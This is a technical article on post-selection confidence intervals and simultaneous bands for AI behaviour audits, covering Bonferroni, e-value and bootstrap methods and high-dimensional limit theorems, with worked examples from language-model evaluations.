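For the estimate of 2.1, the correction mostly moves the interval towards zero and barely widens it. For an estimate five standard errors from zero, it has almost no effect. An estimate just above 1.96 gets an interval of about −0.78 to 0.78, which does not contain the estimate. The conditional interval excludes zero only when the estimate is more than about 3.02 standard errors from zero. This matches Goeman and Solari's rule that p-values should be divided by 0.05 after a filter at 0.05. Under that rule, a selected result is significant at the 5% level only if its original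 p-value was below 0.0025.

The length of a confidence interval that conditions on selection depends heavily on the selection rule. Kivaranovic and Leeb (2018), in *On the length of post-model-selection confidence intervals conditional on polyhedral constraints*, proved that if the rule admits arbitrarily large estimates in both directions, the length of a 1 − α interval is at most 2Φ⁻¹(1 − qα/2) standard errors, where q is the smallest probability of selection across all possible true effects. If the rule selects estimates more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, q is 0.05 and the limit for a 95% interval is 6.05 standard errors, about one and a half times the ordinary length of 3.92.

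The expected length of a conditional interval is infinite if selection keeps only estimates above some value, or only estimates below one. Reporting only the behaviours that became significantly worse is a filter of this kind. Under it, the same estimate of 2.1 standard errors would have a conditional interval from about −24 to 3.4. A true effect of −24 would almost never lead to a report, but in the rare repetitions when it did, the estimates would cluster just above the cut-off of 1.96. An estimate of 2.1 is too close to that cut-off to rule out such an effect.

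An interval with infinite expected length can still be short most of the time. Kivaranovic and Leeb found that when the expected length is infinite, the upper percentiles of the length grow in inverse proportion to the remaining probability, so the length exceeded in one run in 1,000 is about ten times the length exceeded in one run in 100. Reporting only the largest of several estimates also makes the expected length infinite, because the largest estimate must exceed the runner-up. Neufeld and colleagues treat the runner-up's estimate as fixed and truncate the normal curve there. The resulting interval is nearly the ordinary one when the largest estimate is far ahead, but extremely wide when the two are close.

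The construction also requires stating the selection rule exactly. An evaluator who browsed the charts and picked what looked worrying cannot write down F. Sample splitting avoids this requirement by using some of the scenarios to choose behaviours and the rest to compute ordinary intervals, which gives conditional coverage however the behaviours are chosen. In the running example, an even split leaves 50 scenarios for the intervals, so each extends 0.277 points on either side instead of 0.196. The split harms the selection more, because with 50 scenarios only about 15 of the 50 real effects pass the 1.96 rule, compared with 26 with all 100.

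### Limiting the share of misses

Benjamini and colleagues introduced the false coverage rate in 2005, along with a procedure for controlling it. The evaluator selects |S| of the p behaviours and gives each an ordinary interval at level 1 − α|S|/p. In the running example, 73 of 1,000 behaviours are reported, so the level is 1 − 0.05 × 73/1,000, or 99.635%. The critical value is about 2.91, so the intervals extend 0.291 points each way.

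This works because if all 1,000 behaviours had such an interval, an average of 3.65 intervals would miss. Even if every miss fell among the 73 reported behaviours, that would be 5% of the list. A direct calculation for the running example gives 3.56 misses, or 4.9%.

That average combines 92.7% coverage for reported behaviours that did not change with 99.6% coverage for reported behaviours that did. The procedure therefore limits the false coverage rate to 5% without giving every reported behaviour 95% conditional coverage.

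The imagined argument treated the number of reported behaviours as fixed, but in practice it depends on the data. The proof for this level needs the estimates to be independent, or positively dependent in a particular sense. It also restricts the selection rule: if one behaviour's estimate changed but the behaviour stayed on the list, the number of other behaviours on the list must stay the same. A fixed cut-off meets this condition because changing one estimate cannot add or remove another behaviour, but nobody knows whether an informal choice does.

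When the evaluator can assume nothing about dependence or the selection rule, the procedure divides the permitted error by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/p, which is about 7.5 for 1,000 behaviours. In the running example, this raises the confidence level to 99.95% and the critical value to 3.49. This matters for shared-scenario audits because sixty metrics scored on a single session are repeated measurements of one unit, much like many genes measured in a single cell. Xu, Wang and Ramdas (2022) use the gene example in *Post-selection inference for e-value based confidence intervals* to point out that such measurements can depend on each other in arbitrary ways.

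### Intervals from e-values

Xu and colleagues remove both conditions by restricting the kind of interval. An *e-value* is a measure of evidence against a hypothesis. It is never negative and averages at most 1 when the hypothesis is true, so the chance that it reaches 1/α is then at most α. An interval at level 1 − α can therefore consist of every possible effect whose e-value is below 1/α.

For each selected behaviour, Xu and colleagues report such an interval at the level 1 − α|S|/p, the same level as in the original procedure. The proof is short:

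1. The interval for behaviour i misses only if the e-value at its true effect, Eᵢ, is at least p/(α|S|).
2. A miss counts as 1, and when one occurs, α|S|Eᵢ/p is at least 1. So the miss count for behaviour i is never more than α|S|Eᵢ/p.
3. Dividing by |S| to get the share of misses cancels |S| and leaves at most αEᵢ/p for each behaviour on the list.
4. The sum over the list cannot exceed the sum over all p behaviours, and since each Eᵢ averages at most 1, that sum averages at most α.

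The guarantee holds regardless of how the evaluator chose the list or how the estimates are related. It also holds if the evaluator watches the results come in and decides when to stop.

Many intervals already have the required form, including those based on Hoeffding's and Bernstein's inequalities, which apply to scores with a fixed minimum and maximum. The usual 1.96 interval does not, but an analyst can convert a p-value u into an e-value with a *calibrator*, a decreasing function f whose integral from 0 to 1 is at most 1. A common choice is f(u) = (1 − τ)u^(−τ), with τ between 0 and 1. The conversion gives a wider interval. In the running example, the critical value after conversion is 4.65 with τ = 0.5, and 3.79 with the best τ for a list of 73.

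| Interval in the running example | Critical value | What it guarantees after selection |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.96 | Nothing |
| Benjamini–Yekutieli | 2.91 | False coverage rate, under the stated conditions |
| Benjamini–Yekutieli, no conditions | 3.49 | False coverage rate |
| Converted e-value, best τ | 3.79 | False coverage rate |
| Bonferroni | 4.06 | Simultaneous coverage |

The last row is the simplest simultaneous band, which gives each of the p intervals an error rate of α/p. It also holds under any dependence and any selection rule. For an evaluator who needs that generality, the stronger simultaneous guarantee makes the intervals only slightly wider (4.06 against 3.79 or 3.49). E-values are most useful when the analyst can build them directly from the data rather than from p-values.

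Farzaneh and Simeone (2026), in *Post-Selection Distributional Model Evaluation*, apply the idea to choosing among versions of an AI system. For each version they estimate the whole distribution of a performance score, that is, the share of cases scoring x or lower for every x. A safety evaluator could use the same method to bound how often a harm score exceeds each level on the scale. The band runs a distance ε above and below the observed share, where

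ε = √[ln(2/u*) / (2n)], with u* = f⁻¹(p/(α|S|)).

Here n is the number of test cases, p the number of candidate versions, and |S| the number selected. The formula comes from the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, under which the observed curve differs from the true one by more than ε at some point with probability at most 2exp(−2nε²). Setting this bound equal to u* and solving for ε gives the band's half-width. The test cases must be independent, but results for different versions may be correlated in any way, as they will be when all versions are tested on the same cases.

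Farzaneh and Simeone tested the method on text-to-SQL, which means turning a plain-language question into a database query. They ran one small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with 43 generation settings that covered single attempts, choosing the best of several attempts, and repeated revision. The loss combined how closely the query matched a reference query with whether it retrieved the right data. They selected the 30 settings with the lowest average loss, then calculated the loss they could guarantee at each level of reliability while allowing a false coverage rate of 10%. With 50 test examples and results averaged over 100 random draws, the e-value method consistently guaranteed a lower loss than sample splitting.

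How much this favours e-values depends on how the data are split. Farzaneh and Simeone used 60%, 70% or 80% of the examples for selection. By their formulas, the splitting bands then extend 0.27, 0.32 and 0.39 each way, while the e-value band extends 0.25. They also derive the break-even point, which for these numbers is just under half the examples kept for the bands. An even split would therefore have matched the e-value band almost exactly, but left fewer examples for choosing the settings. The e-value method helps most when selection needs most of the data.

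### Conditional or unconditional

Neufeld and colleagues argue that an analyst who reports on something chosen from the data should aim for conditional coverage. Their main evidence is the simulation, mentioned earlier, in which one candidate has a true effect of four standard errors and the others have none. They gave the candidate with the largest estimate a 90% Bonferroni interval, which covered that candidate's true effect in 98.3% of runs. Coverage was 100% when the selected candidate was the one with the real effect, but 81.1% when it was another candidate. The overall figure is high because the candidate with the real effect was selected in about 91% of runs.

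Neufeld and colleagues give the example of a government that tries several programmes and adopts the one with the best results. If it picks the wrong programme, the interval for that programme is also more likely to miss the true effect. In their view, the people who live with the chosen programme do not benefit from the interval being accurate in repetitions where the government chose another.

This failure depends on how strict the selection is. Given that a behaviour was selected, the chance that its Bonferroni interval misses is at most α/p divided by the behaviour's chance of selection. If every behaviour has at least a 1/p chance of being selected, each interval therefore keeps its nominal coverage among the repetitions in which its behaviour is selected. In the running example, every behaviour has at least a 5% chance of passing the 1.96 rule, so its interval misses in at most 0.1%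 of the repetitions in which it passes. In the simulation, each wrong candidate won only about one run in 1,100, far below the required one in 100, and the intervals lost their nominal coverage. The objection therefore applies much more to an evaluator who reports a single winner than to one who reports everything past a moderate threshold.

Some also defend conditional guarantees on principle. *Sampling models for selective inference* (2025) describes two opposing schools and cites work that traces the conditional one to Ronald Fisher. In Fisher's approach, an error rate should refer to repetitions that resemble the actual data in the relevant respects, and producing the same selection would be one such respect. Goeman and Solari reply that this reasoning should apply only to features of the data that carry no information about the effect. The set of behaviours that passed a filter does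 carry such information, because large effects pass more often.

Their own case rests on power. Any procedure that controls errors conditionally also controls them unconditionally, so dropping the conditional requirement can only widen the choice of procedures. They call this observation trivial but give examples where the gain in power is substantial. In one, they simulated 100 hypotheses, up to ten of which were false, each with an effect of three standard errors. A conditional test of the smallest p-value compares it with the second smallest. As the number of real effects grew, the second smallest p-value shrank too, and the conditional test lost power. An unconditional test that also considered only the smallest p-value rejected more often in every setting, and the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure rejected the most hypotheses overall.

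The advantage is not universal. Goeman and Solari acknowledge that if every other hypothesis has a p-value of 1, the conditional test can reject the winner at 0.05, while the unconditional one needs a p-value of roughly 0.05/100. Perry, Xu and colleagues (2024) object more broadly in *Infer-and-widen, or not?* that widened intervals, such as Bonferroni's, stay centred on an estimate that selection has pushed away from the truth, so they need extra width to compensate. In a simulation with 100 candidates and no real effects, they added random noise to the estimates before picking the largest. A conditional interval was then narrower on average than the narrowest symmetric interval that could have achieved the same coverage. The noise leaves some information for the interval, which avoids the extreme lengths that Kivaranovic and Leeb found, but it also makes the evaluator more likely to pick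 the wrong candidate.

Much of the disagreement arises because the two sides want different things from the data. Goeman and Solari treat selection and inference as a single procedure and ask how many true discoveries it makes, so a rejection anywhere in the screen counts as a gain. Someone who has already committed to one programme, however, has no use for discoveries about the others. Neufeld and colleagues accept that readers may reasonably differ over the goal, and that requiring conditional coverage sometimes leaves almost no power.

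### Release decisions and exploratory audits

Suppose a developer will release a model only if no behaviour has become worse by more than 0.5 points. A single missed harm would make that claim false, even in a behaviour that looked unremarkable, so the developer needs simultaneous coverage of all the behaviours. A guarantee on the false coverage rate permits several misses in a list of 73, and neither that guarantee nor conditional coverage applies to the behaviours that the evaluator left out.

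The developer needs only an upper limit on each effect, which lowers the Bonferroni critical value for 1,000 behaviours from 4.06 to 3.89. With 100 scenarios, each upper limit is still 0.389 above its estimate, so the model would pass only if every estimate were below 0.11. About 127 of the 950 unchanged behaviours would have estimates above 0.11 by chance alone. With 900 scenarios, the margin shrinks to 0.13 and the model in the running example would almost always pass. A screen with 100 scenarios is too small for this decision, and choosing a weaker guarantee would only hide that problem. For an audit of 60 metrics, like Anthropic's in September, the two-sided critical value is 3.34, and intervals as narrow as ordinary ones would require about 2.9 times as many scenarios.

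A release decision can also involve a single winner, as when a developer scores 20 versions of a model, picks the one that looks safest and publishes an interval for its rate of harmful responses. The argument of Neufeld and colleagues is strong here, because the interval matters only for the version that ships, and a version that scored well by luck is more likely to be picked. Testing the chosen version again on new scenarios gives an ordinary interval conditional coverage, and avoids the very long intervals that arise when the top scores are close.

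An exploratory audit produces a list of behaviours to investigate further. A few wrong intervals waste some effort but do not invalidate the rest, so limiting the false coverage rate is a sensible aim. In the running example, this reduces the critical value from 4.06 to 2.91, so the same interval width needs about half as many scenarios. The evaluator should fix the selection rule in advance, both to meet the procedure's conditions and because longer lists get narrower intervals. With 500 of the 1,000 behaviours on the list, the critical value is 2.24, and with all of them it returns to the uncorrected 1.96. Goeman and Solari object to this incentive because an evaluator can make every interval look more precise by adding behaviours of no interest.

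Readers can also undo the guarantee by focusing on a subset of the reported intervals. Of the 73 Benjamini–Yekutieli intervals in an average run, about 13 exclude zero, and most readers will notice those. Between three and four of the 13 belong to behaviours that did not change, so about 28% of the noticed intervals miss the true effect. The evaluator can prevent this by selecting behaviours with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, because the widened intervals then all exclude zero. A simultaneous band makes this precaution unnecessary, because its guarantee holds for any subset a reader picks out afterwards.

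## How a simultaneous band is built

A simultaneous band keeps its guarantee after selection, and the proof takes two lines:

1. If all p intervals contain their true effects, then so do all the intervals in any subset S, whatever rule chose S.
2. So P(θᵢ ∈ Cᵢ for every i in S) ≥ P(θᵢ ∈ Cᵢ for every i from 1 to p) ≥ 1 − α.

*Locally Simultaneous Inference* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) gives the same inequality for a single selected target and shows that the bound does not depend on how the target was selected. The evaluator can therefore choose behaviours by a threshold, by browsing the charts or by reading transcripts, without writing the rule down.

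The proof relies on all p intervals, so p must count every behaviour the evaluator could have reported. Suppose the evaluator in the running example selects 73 behaviours with the 1.96 rule and then corrects for 73 comparisons instead of 1,000. The Bonferroni critical value falls from 4.06 to 3.40. Any of the 950 unchanged behaviours whose error exceeds 3.40 standard errors also passes the 1.96 rule, so nearly all the intervals that miss their true values are reported. The reported intervals would all contain their true values in only about 51% of runs.

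Each comparison also counts separately. In Anthropic's September audit, counting all 180 differences instead of the 60 metrics raises the critical value from 3.34 to about 3.6.

### How the critical value grows

Bonferroni's band gives each of the p intervals a chance α/p of missing. The chance that at least one misses is at most the sum of these chances, which is α. If the errors are independent, the chance that all the intervals hold is the product of their separate chances. Each interval then needs coverage of 0.95^(1/p) for 95% joint coverage, which makes the critical value very slightly smaller than Bonferroni's.

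| Behaviours (p) | Bonferroni critical value | Value for independent errors | Width compared with an ordinary interval | Scenarios needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.96 | 1.96 | 1.0 | 196 |
| 10 | 2.81 | 2.80 | 1.4 | 333 |
| 30 | 3.14 | 3.14 | 1.6 | 397 |
| 100 | 3.48 | 3.47 | 1.8 | 467 |
| 1,000 | 4.06 | 4.05 | 2.1 | 600 |
| 10,000 | 4.56 | 4.56 | 2.3 | 731 |

The last column shows the number of scenarios needed for an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of 0.2 when the differences have a standard deviation of 1. The formula is n = [(c + 0.84)s/δ]², where c is the Bonferroni critical value, s is the standard deviation, δ is the true effect, and 0.84 is the 80th percentile of the standard normal distribution.

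Going from 1,000 behaviours to 10,000 adds 131 scenarios, slightly fewer than going from one behaviour to ten. The critical value grows slowly because large normal errors are very rare. The chance of an error beyond x standard errors in either direction is at most 2exp(−x²/2). Setting this equal to α/p and solving for x gives √(2 ln(2p/α)), which the Bonferroni value never exceeds. *Simultaneous Inference for Centre-Outward Rankings of Random Objects* (2026) uses this bound as an upper limit on the critical value of its own band. For 1,000 behaviours the bound is 4.60 and the exact value is 4.06. For a million behaviours the exact value is 5.45.

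### The largest standardised error

Bonferroni's sum counts misses as if no two ever happened in the same run. When behaviours share scenarios, their errors are linked, so misses tend to cluster in a few runs, leaving the others with none. This allows the band to be narrower.

Let T be the largest standardised error in the screen:

T = max over i of |θ̂ᵢ − θᵢ| / seᵢ,

where θ̂ᵢ is the estimate for behaviour i and seᵢ its standard error. If every interval extends c standard errors each way, all of them contain their true effects exactly when T is at most c. The smallest critical value that works is therefore the 95% quantile of T, the value that T stays below in 95% of repetitions. Statisticians call the result a *sup-t* band.

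If all 1,000 errors were perfectly correlated, T would equal the size of a single error, and the critical value would be 1.96. The critical value is about 2.90 when every pair of behaviours has a correlation of 0.9, and about 3.77 when the correlation is 0.5. Zbyněk Šidák proved in 1967 that if the errors are normal, no pattern of correlation can raise it above 4.05, the value for independent errors. Moderate correlation therefore lowers the critical value only a little, and an audit needs heavily overlapping metrics to get a large reduction.

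*Uncertainty Quantification in Forecast Comparisons* (Pohle, Zahn and Lerch, 2026) compares the sup-t and Bonferroni bands in simulations of forecast accuracy. With independent observations, both bands came very close to the stated coverage even across many comparisons, while ordinary intervals fell far short. When observations depended strongly on earlier ones, the sup-t band covered too rarely because the standard errors were too small. Pohle and colleagues recommend the slightly wider Bonferroni band in that case. An evaluator who is unsure whether scenarios are independent has the same reason to prefer Bonferroni, though its larger critical value only partly makes up for wrong standard errors.

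### The multiplier bootstrap

The quantile of T depends on how the errors are correlated, which the evaluator has to learn from the data. The *multiplier bootstrap* does this by simulation. It starts from a table with n rows, one per scenario, and p columns, one per behaviour. Each entry is the difference between the two models on that behaviour in that scenario.

1. Centre each column by subtracting its mean.
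2. Standardise each column by dividing it by its standard deviation.
3. Draw n independent random numbers from the standard normal distribution, one per scenario, and multiply each scenario's whole row by its number.
4. Add up each column and divide the total by √n.
5. Record the largest absolute value among the p results.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 several thousand times. The value that 95% of the recorded maxima do not exceed is the critical value c.
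7. Give each behaviour an interval that extends c standard errors on either side of its estimate.

Centring removes the estimated effects and leaves only the variation between scenarios. The random numbers then turn that variation into simulated errors. Each column's result has a normal distribution with variance 1, and any two columns' results have the same correlation as the columns themselves. Li, Simchi-Levi and Sun (2026) use the method to rank language models in *Low Rank for Rank*, and stress that all columns in a row must share the same random number. Separate numbers would erase the correlations. The critical value of a two-sided band like this one would then rise to the value for independent errors, and the band would lose any narrowing that correlation allows.

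A screen of 1,000 behaviours has 499,500 pairwise correlations, and the bootstrap reproduces their effect without computing any of them. It also works with duplicated metrics. The next section examines whether the simulated errors resemble the real ones when p exceeds n.

This small example shows the arithmetic, though a real band would need far more than four scenarios. The left columns show the differences between two models on three behaviours, and the right columns show those differences after centring and standardising.

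| Scenario | Fraud | Misuse | Flattery | Fraud, standardised | Misuse, standardised | Flattery, standardised | Random number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1.2 |
| 3 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0.8 |

The means are 2, 1 and 0, and the standard deviations (dividing by n) are 1, 2 and 1. With these random numbers, the fraud column adds up to 0.5 − 1.2 − 0.3 − 0.8 = −1.8, and dividing by √4 gives −0.9. The misuse column also gives −0.9 and the flattery column gives 0.6, so the recorded maximum absolute value is 0.9. A second draw of 1.1, 0.4, −0.9 and −1.6 gives a maximum of 2.0, and a third draw of −0.2, 1.5, −0.7 and 0.6 gives 1.5.

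Fraud and misuse always produce the same result, so the maximum is over two independent quantities instead of three. After many draws, the 95% quantile of the maximum settles at 2.24, compared with 2.39 for Bonferroni's band. With standard errors of 0.5, 1 and 0.5, the intervals run from 0.88 to 3.12 for fraud, from −1.24 to 3.24 for misuse and from −1.12 to 1.12 for flattery.

The number of draws matters little once it reaches the thousands. Simulation error typically shifts the band's coverage by about 0.5 percentage points with 2,000 draws and about 0.15 points with 20,000.

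Choosing the wrong rows does much more damage. Each row must be an independent unit, so an evaluator with two sessions per scenario should average them into one row first. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) give an example in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, which mostly uses ordinary rather than simultaneous intervals. They ranked 15 models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects, with 100 questions per subject and 100 wordings of each prompt. Treating every combination of question and wording as a unit gives 570,000 units and makes the models appear clearly separated. When the 57 subject averages are the units, the average scores are unchanged but the intervals overlap, and three models could each rank fourth. A simultaneous band computed from the 570,000 rows would have the same false precision.

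### What the band costs

In the running example the errors are independent, so the bootstrap cannot give a critical value noticeably below Bonferroni's 4.06. Each interval extends 0.41 points on either side of its estimate instead of 0.20. An estimate must exceed 0.406 for its interval to exclude zero, which happens only 2% of the time when the true effect is 0.2. The band therefore detects about one of the 50 real effects, whereas ordinary intervals detect about 26.

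With the band, false alarms fall from 47.5 per run to about one in every 20 runs. The estimates that pass are as exaggerated as after Holm's correction, averaging about 0.44 for a true effect of 0.2. But the band's interval around 0.44 runs from 0.03 to 0.85, so unlike the ordinary interval, it contains the true effect.

With 600 scenarios, the half-width falls to 0.17 and the band detects 40 of the 50 effects. An evaluator using ordinary intervals would need only 196 scenarios to detect 40, but would also flag an average of 47.5 unchanged behaviours, and readers of the report could not tell the two groups apart. If every pair of behaviours had a correlation of 0.5, the critical value would be 3.77, and the band would need about 530 scenarios instead of 600.

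### What a wide band can still rule out

With 100 scenarios, a band that finds one real change in 50 is too wide for finding small changes, but it still limits how large a change could be. For a behaviour with an estimate of 0.2, the interval runs from −0.21 to 0.61. The evaluator cannot say whether the behaviour changed, but can say that it did not change by a full point.

A simultaneous band also supports a claim about all 1,000 behaviours together, which ordinary intervals cannot. In a typical run, the largest estimate is about 0.42, so no interval reaches beyond about 0.83 in either direction. The evaluator can then state with 95% confidence that none of the behaviours moved by more than about 0.83 points. Whether that limit is reassuring depends on the scale and the harm. The screen could detect a collapse in refusals of dangerous requests, but not a slight drift towards flattery.

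Real audits can also be much larger than the running example. Anthropic's September audit used about 2,100 scenarios. If the paired differences there had a standard deviation of 1 point on a ten-point scale, a simultaneous band over all 60 metrics would extend 0.07 points each way, compared with 0.04 for ordinary intervals.

Zrnic and Fithian object more specifically that the band corrects for candidates that were unlikely to be selected. In a clinical trial with one promising treatment and many useless ones, the useless treatments widen the interval for the best one even though they had no chance of being selected. This extra width is limited because the critical value grows slowly with the number of candidates. If 900 of the 1,000 behaviours could never have been reported and the evaluator knew this beforehand, leaving them out would narrow the band by only 14%. Zrnic and Fithian's method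 for leaving out such candidates after seeing the data is another way to narrow the band.

### Bands in recent evaluations of language models

Several evaluations in 2026 used simultaneous intervals, mostly to compare models or languages. *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) is the most like a safety screen. It studied services that classify a user's request and return a probability for each possible answer. An application might act automatically when the top probability is at least 0.9 and otherwise pass the request to a person. Yao and colleagues sent the same 1,000 requests in 51 languages to services from OpenAI, Microsoft and Perplexity. They compared the share handled automatically in each of 50 languages with the share in English, so n was 1,000 and p was 50.

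The critical value came from 10,000 resamples, each of 1,000 items drawn with replacement from the original 1,000. It was the 95% quantile of the largest standardised error in each resample. Every language used the same resamples, which preserves the correlations between languages, just as shared random numbers do. The observed share was lower than in English for all 50 languages on all three services. The band confirmed the difference for 45 languages on OpenAI's service, 44 on Microsoft's and 47 on Perplexity's.

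In an exploratory study of OpenAI's service with 150 other items, 37 languages differed from English when judged by ordinary intervals, but only 23 did when judged by the band. With 1,000 items, 45 differed when judged by the band, so it had missed most of these differences earlier because the sample was too small. In the exploratory study, Yao and colleagues also tried thresholds of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.95 and computed a separate band for each, so the 95% guarantee covers 50 comparisons at one threshold. A reader who picks the most striking of the four thresholds is choosing among 200 comparisons, for which Bonferroni's critical value would be 3.66 instead of 3.29.

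The bootstrap gave a critical value of 3.18 for the share handled automatically, a little below Bonferroni's 3.29. For calibration error, which measures how far the stated probabilities are from the actual accuracy, it gave 3.48. A value above Bonferroni's is possible because the 3.29 is calculated for normal errors, and the calibration measure is noisy with only 150 items, as Yao and colleagues acknowledge. Resampling the items can capture such departures from normality, but using normal multipliers cannot because they simulate only normal errors.

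In the 1,000-item study, the band detected no difference in calibration error between English and any other language on OpenAI's service. The observed differences were at most 1.8 points, and the typical interval extended 3.6 points each way, so for a typical language the band rules out a difference of much more than 5 points. By contrast, the share handled automatically was as much as 32 points lower than for English.

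Li and colleagues used bands to decide which leaderboard positions the data can support. They analysed 81,150 votes from LM Arena, a site where people compare two models' responses, covering 30 models and ten kinds of task. A model's rank depends on how many rivals score higher, so they computed a band for the differences in score, taking each rival's score minus the model's. If three rivals have intervals entirely above zero, the model can be fourth at best, and if five have intervals entirely below zero, it can be 25th at worst.

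The number of comparisons the band must cover depends on the claim. Ranking one model on one task requires 29 differences, ranking it on all ten tasks requires 290, and ranking every model on every task requires 4,350. The corresponding Bonferroni critical values are 3.13, 3.76 and 4.39, while the estimates stay the same.

Li and colleagues could determine whether Gemini 2.5 Pro belonged in the top ten on all ten tasks in 87% of cases, compared with 61% when analysing each task separately. With a fifth of the votes, these figures fell to 22% and 4%. Their method does better because it assumes that a few underlying abilities explain performance on all the tasks, which lets votes on one task inform the others. With all the votes, the intervals contained the reference rank 95.8% of the time, but this is only a partial check because the reference came from the same votes. In simulations, where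 the true ranks were known, the single-task intervals contained the true rank in every trial but averaged about 37 places wide in a field of 50.

*Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai, 2026) lets each model's score vary with the prompt. The example uses five older models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, from a set of about 55,000 human comparisons. For short prompts, the simultaneous intervals for rank were narrow enough to separate some of the models. The intervals widened as prompts became longer, until they could no longer separate several of the models. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues, 2026) constructs simultaneous intervals for ranking scores that remain valid when a machine-learning model, such as an automated judge, helps estimate people's preferences. It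 gives both the Bonferroni formula and a critical value from simulated maxima.

A band makes intervals wide enough to stay valid after selection, but it leaves the selected estimate too high. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) addresses both problems for developers who try many prompts and report the best. Its method, SIREN, repeatedly splits the test questions, uses one part to weight the candidate prompts and the other to score them, and averages the results. It then builds a band over all the models and search budgets using a multiplier bootstrap with 2,000 draws, each of which uses one random number per question.

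The test of SIREN covered mathematics and law questions, 11 open-weight models, two methods of searching for prompts and four budgets. Scoring the best prompt on the same questions used to choose it overstated the reference value by an average of 1.0 to 3.1 percentage points, depending on the subject and search method. SIREN's average error was at most 0.2 points. The comparison favours SIREN because the reference value uses SIREN's own rule for weighting prompts, while a developer who deploys only the best prompt is estimating something slightly different. The proof that the band is valid also assumes that the numbers of models, budgets and prompts stay fixed as the number of questions grows, which is the opposite of a screen where behaviours outnumber scenarios.

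## When behaviours outnumber the evaluation sample

The running example has ten times as many behaviours as scenarios, and a screen of sparse autoencoder features can have an even higher ratio. A simultaneous band can provably keep its coverage in such a screen if the sample is large enough, but the proofs do not establish that 100 scenarios are enough. At that size, coverage depends mainly on how the scores are distributed, and rare behaviours cause the worst failures.

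### Why p can exceed n

Some classical methods fail once p exceeds n. Hotelling's T² test, for example, combines many estimates into one measure of distance from zero. The calculation inverts the *covariance matrix*, a table of the variance of each behaviour's scores and the covariance of each pair. With 1,000 behaviours and 100 scenarios, the estimated matrix is 1,000 × 1,000 but has a rank of at most 99, so it has no inverse.

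A simultaneous band needs only the distribution of the largest standardised error, which the multiplier bootstrap simulates without inverting a matrix. The simulation works if every entry in the estimated correlation matrix is close to its true value. The largest error among these entries grows very slowly as p increases. In the running example, each estimated correlation has a standard error of about 0.1, and the largest of the 499,500 errors is about 0.45. Errors that large are rare, and together the errors shift the critical value by only about 0.02.

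Bonferroni's band does not use correlations, but it requires each estimate to follow the normal curve much further into the tails than an ordinary interval does. With 1,000 behaviours, each interval may miss its true value only once in 20,000 runs, so the band's coverage depends on whether an average of 100 scores is still close to normal four standard errors from the centre.

### The limit theorem and its rates

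Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and Kato (2012), in *Gaussian approximations and multiplier bootstrap for maxima of sums*, proved the central result. Let xᵢⱼ be the score difference in scenario i on behaviour j, minus its true mean. Let T₀ be the largest of the p sums (1/√n) Σᵢ xᵢⱼ, and let Z₀ be the largest of p normal variables with the same covariances. Then

sup over t of |P(T₀ ≤ t) − P(Z₀ ≤ t)| ≤ C n^(−c),

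provided that B²(log pn)⁷/n shrinks at least as fast as some power of n. Here B limits the size of the scores, and c and C are positive constants that do not depend on n or p. The scenarios must be independent, and the variances must stay between two fixed positive limits, but the correlations between behaviours can take any form. The multiplier bootstrap is valid under the same condition. Listing every behaviour twice, once with its sign reversed, extends the result to two-sided bands.

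Because p enters only through its logarithm, it can be far larger than n. Going from 1,000 behaviours to a million adds only 6.9 to log(pn). *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* proves a version of the result for estimates divided by their estimated standard errors, as in the bands described here. These results concern plain averages. If an analyst must first estimate nuisance parameters, a further condition applies, which Belloni, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2015) call near-orthogonality in *Uniformly Valid Post-Regularization Confidence Regions for Many Functional Parameters in Z-Estimation Framework*.

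With n = 100 scenarios and p = 1,000 behaviours, log(pn) is 11.5, and its seventh power divided by n is about 270,000. The theorem's guarantee holds only when this quantity is small, so it doesn't apply here.

Later work improved the rate. *Improved Central Limit Theorem and bootstrap approximations in high dimensions* (Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues, 2019) reduced the power of the logarithm from seven to five and made the error shrink faster with n. It also obtained a still better rate for scores that are symmetric around their mean, using a bootstrap that randomly multiplies each row by +1 or −1. *Nearly optimal central limit theorem and bootstrap approximations in high dimensions* (Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and Koike, 2020) improved the rate for behaviours that are not near-duplicates of one another.

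The table shows these bounds with B and the unknown constants set to 1. The fourth column uses the approximate dimensions of Anthropic's September audit. The last column gives how many scenarios are needed to reduce the bound on the coverage error for 1,000 behaviours to 5 percentage points.

| Result | Bound on the coverage error | n = 100, p = 1,000 | n = 2,100, p = 60 | Scenarios for a bound of 0.05 |
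|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original theorem | (log⁷(pn)/n)^(1/6) | 8.0 | 4.9 | 7 × 10¹⁹ |
| 2019, any correlations | (log⁵(pn)/n)^(1/4) | 6.7 | 3.2 | 11 trillion |
| 2020, no near-duplicates | (log p)^(3/2) log n/√n | 8.4 | 1.4 | 40 million |
| 2019, symmetric scores | (log³(pn)/n)^(1/2) | 3.9 | 0.9 | 4.4 million |

A difference between two probabilities cannot exceed 1, so a bound above 1 is uninformative. None of these results guarantees a band's coverage at n = 100, and none gives a useful guarantee for the much larger audit. The true constants might be smaller than 1, but B is at least 1, and usually larger, for scores with unit variance.

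Better proofs can tighten the error bound only so far. Chernozhukov and colleagues constructed distributions for which the error is at least a constant times B(log p)^(3/2)/√n, so their bound is within a factor of log n of the best possible. They also mention a conjecture that the fourth-root rate is nearly optimal when behaviours may duplicate one another. *Cubic-Root Gaussian Approximation under Unrestricted Covariance* (2026) reaches a cube-root rate but leaves the bootstrap to future work. *High-Dimensional Gaussian and Bootstrap Approximation* (November 2026) gives rates near 1/√n for general covariances and includes the bootstrap. But 1/√n is 0.1 when n is 100, before multiplying by any logarithms or constants.

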